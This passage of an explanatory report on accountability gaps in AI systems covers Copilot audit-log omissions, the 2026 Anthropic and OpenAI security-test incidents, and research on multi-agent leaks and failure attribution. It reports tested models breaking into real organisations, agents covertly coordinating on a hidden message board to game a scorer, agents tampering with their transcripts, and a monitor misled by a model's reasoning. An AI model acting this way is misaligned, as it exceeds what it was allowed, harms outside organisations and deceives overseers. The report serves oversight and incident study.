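- changes to Application Insights, a monitoring service that can record the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version

These omissions were worse in combination. A person with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous visitors and switched off its conversation log, and the audit log would have recorded neither change. It would not have recorded the visitors' conversations either, because Copilot interaction entries require a signed-in user. Datadog does not report that anybody did this. For the affected period, it suggests checking who signed in to Copilot Studio, which can narrow the list of suspects but cannot show what they changed.

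Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025. MSRC reproduced it, rated it "important" and had all four kinds of log entry working by October. In November Datadog found that two of them, for sign-in settings and Application Insights, were missing again. MSRC announced another fix for January 2026, after which one of the two appeared some of the time. On 2 March MSRC said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog was still seeing inconsistent results when it published eight days later.

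Datadog sells monitoring software that reads these logs, and Pistachio was building a product on them, so both companies had a commercial reason to look for missing entries. But any customer could copy their method, which was to perform a known action and check whether the expected entry appeared. Datadog's experience in November suggests repeating the check after a fix.

### Confidential emails in Copilot's answers

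Companies can label an email confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing it, but in early 2026 Copilot processed some of these emails anyway. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Microsoft confirmed Copilot Chat had returned content from such emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. Microsoft first spotted the problem on 21 January. Inboxes were apparently unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Fox News reported that Microsoft blamed a coding error and deployed a fix worldwide, but did not disclose how many organisations were affected.

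This time Microsoft issued an advisory. A complete audit log would have helped customers act on it, since an entry can include the label of each item Copilot read. If Copilot filled in that field correctly in January, a company could have searched the log for its confidential label and found the affected emails.

### What Microsoft documents now

Microsoft's documentation in July 2025 already stated that audit records include references to the files Copilot accessed. A February 2026 version defines the field for these references as covering "all resources" that Copilot accessed for a request, with the type of access, whether it succeeded, any sensitivity label and any policy that blocked it. The log is on by default for customers who have enabled auditing.

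Microsoft's May 2026 documentation for Copilot Studio lists all four kinds of change that Datadog had found missing from the audit log. According to the same documentation, conversation logging excludes some channels, requires users to have a Microsoft 365 licence, and does not cover customers in Microsoft's FedRAMP environments, which serve the US government.

Neither log holds the text of a conversation. The entries carry identifiers, and an auditor has to find the text elsewhere, for example through a separate tool in Purview, Microsoft's compliance service. That search can fail. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) describes entries that show the user, time, application and files but not the prompt. The customer may never have set a policy to capture the text, the user may lack the right kind of mailbox, or the investigator may lack permission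 to read text that was captured.

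## The 2026 test incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI: responsibility split between teams and contractors

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can attack computer systems. They switch off the safeguards that would normally block an attack to measure what the model can do, and they rely on a sealed environment to contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of real organisations. Both companies had far better records of what happened than Microsoft's customers had in the Copilot case. Anthropic's transcripts showed the intrusions step by step, but nobody had searched them. OpenAI staff noticed warning signs at least three times before the intrusion, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed.

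### Who had to keep Anthropic's tests offline

Anthropic uses outside companies for some of its security tests, including a startup called Irregular. Irregular built the environments for capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of secret text from another machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet, and in six runs models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

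Anthropic does not say which company was responsible for making sure the environment was sealed. It attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and later in the same post to a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about. In a misunderstanding, Irregular, the partner, might have left the connection open deliberately because it thought Anthropic wanted it, while Anthropic assumed there was none. In a misconfiguration, both companies wanted a sealed environment, but somebody set it up wrongly. A written agreement would have prevented the misunderstanding but not necessarily the misconfiguration, which somebody could have caught by trying to open a public web page from inside the environment.

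*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, describes internet access as "unintentionally made available", which suggests a wrong setting. But it also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. An open connection was therefore not an obvious mistake to anyone who came across it, and the two companies had to decide for each test whether to allow access. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. The old process was probably too informal, although neither company has published the documents that would show this.

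This is an ownership gap. Anthropic lists several checks that could have exposed the problem, including carefully testing every internet path before the runs began and monitoring the logs live. It says both companies could also have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to get things fixed, but it doesn't tell an auditor which party was responsible.

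The prompt made matters worse by telling the model it had no internet access when the connection was open, which gave the model a reason to treat a real company's website as part of the exercise. In one scenario, Irregular had invented a company name that matched a real but little-known web domain, which its usual background check had missed. Irregular says the model's instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses, but the prompts did not restrict the model to those addresses. The invented name would have been harmless in a sealed environment, and the open connection would have been less dangerous if the prompt had listed the permitted targets.

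Models from Meta and Google also broke into outside companies' systems during tests by Irregular. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Willison also quotes a later report that Google confirmed three intrusions from May. Each AI company could see only its own models' runs, so Irregular was probably the only party that could have noticed the problem recurring across customers.

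### Transcripts that nobody had searched

Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own on 21 July. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations. The two it reached had noticed nothing, so the intrusions might well have remained unknown without the review. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its findings on 30 July.

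Six of the 141,006 runs in the review were affected, or about one in 23,500. In four of them, the model attacked the same organisation, where it extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

Each transcript held the evidence of its own intrusion, so there was no recording or linking gap, but nobody had the job of checking the transcripts. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

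Sampling works badly for events this rare. If a reviewer picks one run in a hundred at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the six affected runs is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. If the reviewer picks one run in ten, it is about 47%. A reviewer who picks an affected run still has to recognise what the transcript shows. Anthropic does not say how large its samples were.

Such incidents are hard to recognise because, as Irregular points out, the logs of a hacking test are full of hacking, so ordinary security monitors flag most of what the model is supposed to do. By its count, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This explains why a search for suspicious behaviour would fail, but it is a weaker excuse for not searching for connections to public internet addresses, which should not have appeared at all in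 a sealed test.

The first review also missed an incident. Anthropic reported in September that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to outside systems in January 2026, three months before the earliest case disclosed in July. The July review had covered transcripts in which Anthropic believed the model could have obtained internet access. It relied on a search by an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts that also had access. The search therefore depended on knowing which environments had internet access, and the company had been wrong about this. Anthropic found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

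Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. No outside party has repeated the search.

In the September assessment, Anthropic also revised its view of who or what was at fault. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because the models had generally written that their targets were simulated. It now says it should have "avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what the model wrote. The PocketOS agent's confession has the same weakness as evidence, although it was written after the agent acted, while these models wrote their statements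 beforehand.

To test the written explanations, Anthropic reran the models from points within the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the incidents, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as often as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, and it attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

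### New rules for outside testers

After the incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Tests should have no internet access by default, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. In the prompt, testers should state what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the environment. A monitor configured with the permitted scope should alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes outside it.

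These rules would probably have prevented all four incidents, and they assign most of the checks to the outside tester. But unless Anthropic also checked the configuration itself, it would still be relying on a contractor to get it right. In July it promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors but did not describe that work. It has also built a classifier that blocks a model's action if the model unexpectedly obtains internet access. Anthropic presents the classifier as one of the measures that let its internal tests resume, but does not make clear whether it covers contractors' environments.

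### What OpenAI's staff saw before the intrusion

In OpenAI's incident, responsibility was split between teams. The incident happened within the company's own research systems, so no contractor stood between the people who owned the test and those who could stop it. OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It gave each agent a separate task and intended the agents to work alone. But they all fetched software packages from the same internal store, and some began using it as a message board, leaving notes for others to find. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that used the board broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

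OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how much its staff had noticed:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning on the research network led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
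| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that an unauthorised user had administrator control of the store | They took the store offline and rebuilt it with tighter rules; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders stopped the tests and connected them to the intrusion at Hugging Face |

The decision of 27 June matters most because the responders had already found both the board and the test behind it, two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like the exercise working as planned. The staff on call may also not have known about the sighting in May. OpenAI does not say whether anyone told them, or whom they told in turn.

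OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the existence of the message board, and the significance of the agents' communication, were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Responders had identified such a board eight days earlier, but their finding was not shared widely enough. The July response dealt mainly with the store. OpenAI removed the login that the agents shared, blocked the weak points it knew of and reported a flaw to the store's developer. These steps made sense for faulty software, but the agents' readiness to use the store this way was a separate problem. On 8 July the agents set up a new board in the rebuilt store.

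OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team could reasonably have seen the incident as a compromised server, and a research team could have seen it as a model cheating on a test. Neither team would necessarily have considered the combination its responsibility.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its investigation, and said it had also found the address of OpenAI's store. Until then, Hugging Face had not known who the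 intruder was, and OpenAI had the agents' records but had not searched them for an attack on anyone else.

### What a single run could not show

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

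A reviewer who had read just one transcript would have seen that something was wrong. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" But OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding work and had paid less attention to research tests like these. A single transcript also would not have shown how many agents were involved or how they divided the work.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work originating with this coordinator, sometimes through other agents. When an assignment had passed through several agents, an auditor could not have traced the delegation chain from the last agent's transcript alone. Some agents also sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments that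 gave the others information. Such a run looks like an ordinary failure in a table of results, although it may have been a success for the group.

The wider view also changed the apparent goal of the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR, which traced the discussions on the board, thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to make a false solution pass. Someone designing the next test would hide the answers under OpenAI's explanation but remove the impossible tasks under METR's.

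METR reconstructed these events by matching messages on the board to the transcript actions that posted them. Its roughly 1,300 transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated the action times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. It also looked for the source of each message in a random sample of 100. From this it concluded that its transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, but only a little over 90% of the activity, because parts of many transcripts were missing.

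Agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and some found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they do.

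METR had to use AI agents to read most of the transcripts because many were millions of tokens (short units of text) long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR reports that the agents made a number of errors, and that it noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out.

### OpenAI's new rule for alerts

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and eventually to all work in which a model has tools. It wants the system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts will page someone at any hour, and the person paged can end the experiment. If the teams cannot prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

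The pausing rule is probably the most useful change because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule, the same staff would have had to show that the alert was false to continue the test, but they had just confirmed that it was true.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be right, but people had detected the behaviour weeks earlier without such a system. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tried similar monitors on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation.

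The organisational changes are less complete. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. It says it will specify which teams must take part in a response and clarify who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The report names no teams or job titles for these decisions. It also does not say whether any of the new monitors compares runs with one another, which would be necessary to identify a group of agents rather than separate agents behaving oddly.

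### Would either remedy have helped the other company?

OpenAI's rule about pausing would not have helped Anthropic, where no alert went off. Anthropic and Irregular each relied on an assumption about the network that neither had checked, and the easiest remedy was a test before the first run. Such a test would have helped OpenAI less, because it had configured its environment to keep the agents off the internet and a check of the settings would probably have passed. OpenAI needed someone who would receive the May and June warnings together and who had the authority and a reason to act on them.

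More staff reading more transcripts would have helped Anthropic considerably, because one affected transcript was enough to reveal an intrusion. At OpenAI, extra readers might only have produced more reports like the one from 27 June.

### How much outsiders have checked

Much of this history comes only from the companies involved. METR examined the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and its figures for the message board are the best independent evidence about either incident. But OpenAI set those dates, which excluded the sighting in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says nothing important was removed without acknowledgement. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside the agreed scope, and METR did not see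 OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the advice of 27 June, what the leaders knew in early July and the claim about earlier detection.

Outsiders have confirmed even less of Anthropic's account. The number of affected runs, the dates and the statement that two organisations had noticed nothing come from Anthropic. It has not named the organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) pointed out, so nobody else can check with them. Irregular confirms that its environments had unintended internet access but traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different one for each of its three original incidents. The two companies may only be defining the problem differently, but neither has explained the discrepancy.

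Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The investigation will initially run for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR could ask them which company was responsible for closing the connection, but the agreement, as Anthropic describes it, does not cover Irregular's staff or documents.

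## Experiments on what inspecting single components misses

A reviewer at OpenAI who read only one agent's transcript could not have told how many agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An incident like this shows that a partial view can mislead, but not how often. Experiments can measure how often, because researchers decide beforehand what counts as a leak or an error and then check which inspections find it.

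### Leaks behind a clean final answer

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private data agents pass to each other while producing a final answer. Its 1,000 office tasks were split evenly between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task came with a "vault" of private facts, typically 29, and needed about three of them. To schedule a follow-up appointment, for instance, an agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. Two specialists rated every fact, and it was permitted only if both thought the task probably or definitely needed it. Any other fact from the vault counted as a leak wherever it appeared.

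Each of five language models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent. Half of the tasks included an attack, such as a document with malicious instructions. After excluding 21 runs that timed out or left incomplete records, the researchers had 4,979 paired runs.

To find leaks, they searched for marker strings they had planted in the vault and for patterns such as the format of a credit card number. They then used a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to judge whether a passage revealed a fact in other words, for example by mentioning diabetes treatment instead of the diagnosis code. The language model check accounted for 82% of the leaks they classified, so a filter that only matches patterns would miss most of them.

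With two agents, the final answer leaked in 27.2% of runs, messages between the agents in 68.8%, and their shared memory in 46.7%. At least one of the three leaked in 68.9% of runs. Memory did not add to that total because it leaked only in runs where the final answer or the messages also leaked.

The paper's best-known claim, that audits of final outputs "miss 41.7% of violations", understates the problem because 41.7% is a share of all runs, not of violations. In 2,076 of the 4,979 runs (41.7%), a leak occurred inside the system but the final answer was clean. A leak occurred somewhere in 68.9% of runs and in the final answer in 27.2%, so an output check would have missed about 61% of the runs that leaked (41.7/68.9).

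| Model | Final answer leaked | Clean answer, leak inside | Share of leaking runs that an output check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 41.3% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 48.7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 34.2% | 45% |
| All five | 27.2% | 41.7% | 61% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, but an output check would also have revealed the least about its leaks. A company that examined only the model's answers would have seen a leak rate of 3.3% and might reasonably have investigated no further.

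Filters on the final answer also miss internal leaks. In a separate set of tasks without attacks, one such filter cut leaks in the answer from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%. The researchers then built a prototype that also filtered messages and memory. Over 120 tasks, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because it removed facts that some agents needed.

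### How firm the AgentLeak figures are

A single agent leaked in 43.2% of its final answers, while two agents splitting the work leaked in 27.2%. An auditor who compared only these answers would conclude that the second agent had improved privacy. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinator received a more structured version of the task, which may have shortened the answers on its own. They did not give the single agent the same structure, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

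They also conclude that a second agent raises total exposure 1.6 times, from 43.2% to 68.9%. Part of that increase comes from counting leaks in one place for the single agent and in three for the pair, although a single agent can also call tools and write logs. In a sample of 100 tasks per model, agents put unneeded private facts into tool calls in 62% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model. If the main comparison had included tool calls, the single agent's measured exposure might have been much higher.

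The rates vary widely with the set-up. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in 28% to 35% of runs, compared with 68.8% in the main experiment. Attacks can't explain the difference, although the researchers say they do, because messages leaked in 69.3% of the main runs without attacks. In the tasks they used to test filters, the unfiltered answers leaked more often than the internal channels (48% against 31%). AgentLeak is therefore better evidence that the gap exists than of its size.

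Detection errors are a smaller concern. The detection pipeline wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages, and the judge model missed 7.4% of leaking ones. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because of the misses, but false alarms raise the rates. If errors are independent, a clean run of five passages has a 22% chance (1 − 0.952⁵) of at least one false alarm. Still, a specialist who reviewed 100 detected leaks confirmed 94, so false alarms probably do not explain much of the result.

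A bigger limitation is that all five models date from 2024, and their makers have since released several newer generations. Newer models may disclose less to each other, or they may pass on longer files. The experiment was also only in English, and it tested only pairs of agents, so it doesn't show what happens in a system of ten.

### Does sharing inside a system count as a leak?

If both agents run on one company's machines, one can pass the whole patient file to the other without any outsider seeing it. Whether this is a violation depends on the rule. AgentLeak applies a strict version of data minimisation, the principle that nobody should use or share more personal data than a task requires.

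El Yagoubi and colleagues largely accept this objection. They distinguish breaches of the minimisation rule from increased risk of exposure and from actual disclosure to an unauthorised party, and say they mainly measure breaches. They defend the strict rule by citing EU data protection law and US health data law, both of which limit internal use as well as disclosure. But they say the legal status of messages between agents is unsettled.

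The objection is strong when a single operator runs every agent and secures the logs, but much weaker when the agents belong to different firms. In the furniture company's chain, sending the full customer record to the mail plugin would mean giving it to another business. AgentLeak did not vary who operated the agents, so its 68.8% cannot be taken as a rate of disclosure between companies. Whichever rule a company adopts, auditors cannot tell from the final answer whether the agents followed it.

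### Naming the responsible agent from a complete log

An auditor who can read every message still has to work out which agent caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of 184 failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were questions that required web research or work with files.

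They call a mistake by agent i at step t decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. Formally, Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, where τ is the original run, τ′ is the corrected run, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If several mistakes qualify, they use the earliest. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

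When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but found the right step less often than random guessing would have. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Results have since improved considerably, with *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) correctly identifying the responsible agent in 72.3% of the same 184 failures and the decisive step in 52.7%. The method maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and asks a model to choose the decisive step. In one log, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings, an assistant overlooked a film in it, and a later step gave the wrong count.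 The map linked these three steps, and comparing the table with the assistant's reading of it revealed the omission.

The method contributed more to this than newer models did. When Deng and colleagues ran the older methods with GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, the best of them found the right step in 31.5% of cases. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also traces how errors spread, and adds a search for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Its method beat the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 points on hand-built systems and 4.40 points on automatically generated ones. Deng and colleagues did not compare their method with this one, so it is unclear which performs better.

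Scores are much higher when researchers insert the errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, injected one controlled error into each and kept those that then failed. On 300 of the text runs, Deng and colleagues found the right step 80.3% of the time, and the simple method of reading the whole log at once reached 69.7%. The labels are more certain in this benchmark, but an inserted error probably stands out more than one an agent makes by itself.

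### What a complete log has to contain

The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not all the input it received. An agent that ignored an instruction and an agent that never received it may produce the same output. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that the missing input makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably.

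One study collected 220 new failures from three agent systems, along with the inputs, including prompts, earlier messages and the agents' configuration. It then hid parts of this record to measure how much the auditing software's accuracy fell. The last row of the table shows the results when the software could also rerun the system from a suspected step.

| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
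|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Inputs, outputs and configuration | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The fuller record helped more than the reruns. In a composed system, that record may be harder to get, because an agent's input can include another company's system prompt, which suppliers often keep confidential. Even with the full record, the exact step was misidentified in about two thirds of cases. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, accuracy was 8% for failures in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third.

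These figures are for an auditor who knows the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy from the full record fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. The benchmarks also contain only tasks that failed. An email that reaches the right customer but includes a private note counts as a success, so these scores don't measure how well the methods would find the agent that added the note.

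Naming the agent is also easier than naming the step. An agent may act many times in one log, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). The method with the best agent score on Who&When, 72.3%, can help a developer decide where to look first. Its output would be weak evidence for blaming a supplier, though, because it names the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases.

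### One log, two responsible agents

Some disagreements about responsibility would remain even with a perfect method. Suppose a research agent invents a figure and a checking agent lets it through. Zhang and colleagues assign responsibility to the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, which here is the research agent's. Chen and colleagues place responsibility at the point where failure became inevitable. They would blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker let the figure through.

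If two companies supplied these agents, which one was at fault would depend on the choice of rule, even though the log would be the same. Companies that want an auditor to settle such cases need to agree beforehand who is responsible for catching whose mistakes, because otherwise the audit will have the same ownership gap.

Experts also disagree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, before they discussed their differences. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations and that benchmarks with one correct answer make models look worse than they are. The models did well when several answers from each were compared with the views of several experts. A ranked list of plausible causes is a sensible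 start to an investigation, but someone still has to choose among them before assigning responsibility.

### Recovering authorship when the log is gone

Sometimes the auditor has only the finished text, for example because an employee pasted it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to recover which agent wrote which part. The technique, implicit execution tracing, puts a hidden statistical mark in each agent's text as the agent writes it.

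A language model writes one token at a time by scoring every candidate for the next one. Each agent has its own secret key, which slightly raises some scores and lowers others in a pattern that changes with the preceding tokens. A reader notices nothing. An auditor who holds a registry of all the keys can calculate, for each token j and each agent a, a number x_j(a) that measures how well the token fits that agent's pattern. The auditor then averages it over a window of w tokens, 64 in the main tests:

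f(t, a) = (1/w) · Σ x_j(a), for j from t to t + w − 1

The average is consistently positive with the right key and stays near zero with the wrong one. One token gives almost no evidence of which key is right, but 64 are usually enough to tell. Software moves the window along the text, looks for points where the leading agent changes, and assigns each stretch between them to the agent with the strongest signal.

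In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from the unmarked text were right for less than 33%. A more suitable comparison is an older statistical method that matched passages to a profile of each agent without using marks. It reached 73% to 77%, so the marks added 5 to 12 percentage points.

The researchers then removed the agents' names from Who&When logs, recovered them from the marks, and reran the three attribution methods of Zhang and colleagues. The methods had identified the responsible agent in 33% to 54% of cases when marked logs kept their original names. With recovered names, they did so in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases. With neither names nor marks, the figure was 0% to 4%, because the methods had almost no way to tell which agent was which.

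Nian and colleagues call the recovered result "usable attribution", which is too generous. According to Zhang and colleagues, picking at random from the agents that took part would be right in about 29% of cases in the automatically generated systems, which Nian and colleagues mainly used. Nian and colleagues also claim that marking barely affects attribution when the log is intact, but this is hard to judge. They report using a small Llama model, yet their figures for intact, unmarked logs are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues published for GPT-4o.

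The marks show the order in which agents' passages appear in the final text, which may differ from the order in which the agents communicated. An agent that influenced the result without writing any of the surviving text leaves no mark. In the furniture company's email, the marks might identify the agent that wrote the sentence about the customer's credit, but not the one that fetched the credit record. The marks cannot trace tool calls that leave no text, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

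Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by a little over five percentage points, and replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text reduced it by about as much. Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge marks. The same key is used to make and check a mark, so whoever holds the registry could probably also produce text in any agent's name. The technique also requires every operator to install the marking software and register a key before anything goes wrong. Operators who can agree on that could presumably also agree to keep better logs, which would give an auditor more information. The marks are most useful as a backup for text that has left the system where the logs are kept.

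### How rarely auditors examine whole systems

Aircraft makers have to test each component and how the components work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for similar practice in AI. They started with 4,259 documents from six databases and their own collection, and found 58 that described an audit of a system's integration as well as its model.

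These audits covered connections between components, between a system and its surroundings, and between several systems. They assessed qualities that a test of the model alone would miss, such as whether the parts are compatible and whether anyone oversees the whole system. Healthcare was the most common setting, at 34.5%, followed by hiring at 12.1%. Only 29.3% of the audits dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, the categories closest to today's agents.

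Of the 58 documents, 38 (65.5%) proposed or conceptualised an audit instead of applying an existing method. Davis and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where certification requires independent auditors, a traceable process and tests at the level where the fault could occur. They also cite a 2025 study by Rismani and colleagues, which found that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

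Davis and colleagues ran their searches in November 2024, before most of the agent systems and experiments described here existed, and they left out benchmarks that did not mention auditing. They also counted only published documents, so they would have missed any audit that a company kept private.

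## The Model Context Protocol and OAuth: passing a user's authority along a chain

Failure attribution tries to work out after the event which agent did what. A composed system can instead include part of that information in each request, in the credential that a service checks before it acts. Many AI applications connect to tools and data sources through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP takes its rules for credentials from OAuth, the web's usual standard for letting one application act on a user's behalf in another. A service can use these credentials to identify who is calling and for whom, but only if each company in the chain handles its credentials correctly.

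### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who used its compiler could name a file for the debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so it gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in the compiler's directory, which also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing file because the compiler's licence covered it.

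The compiler had the right to change the billing file, and presumably the user did not. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the licence. The compiler could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Its code was correct until Tymshare added the licence. Blocking the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants access to it. A user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file has no such capability to give.

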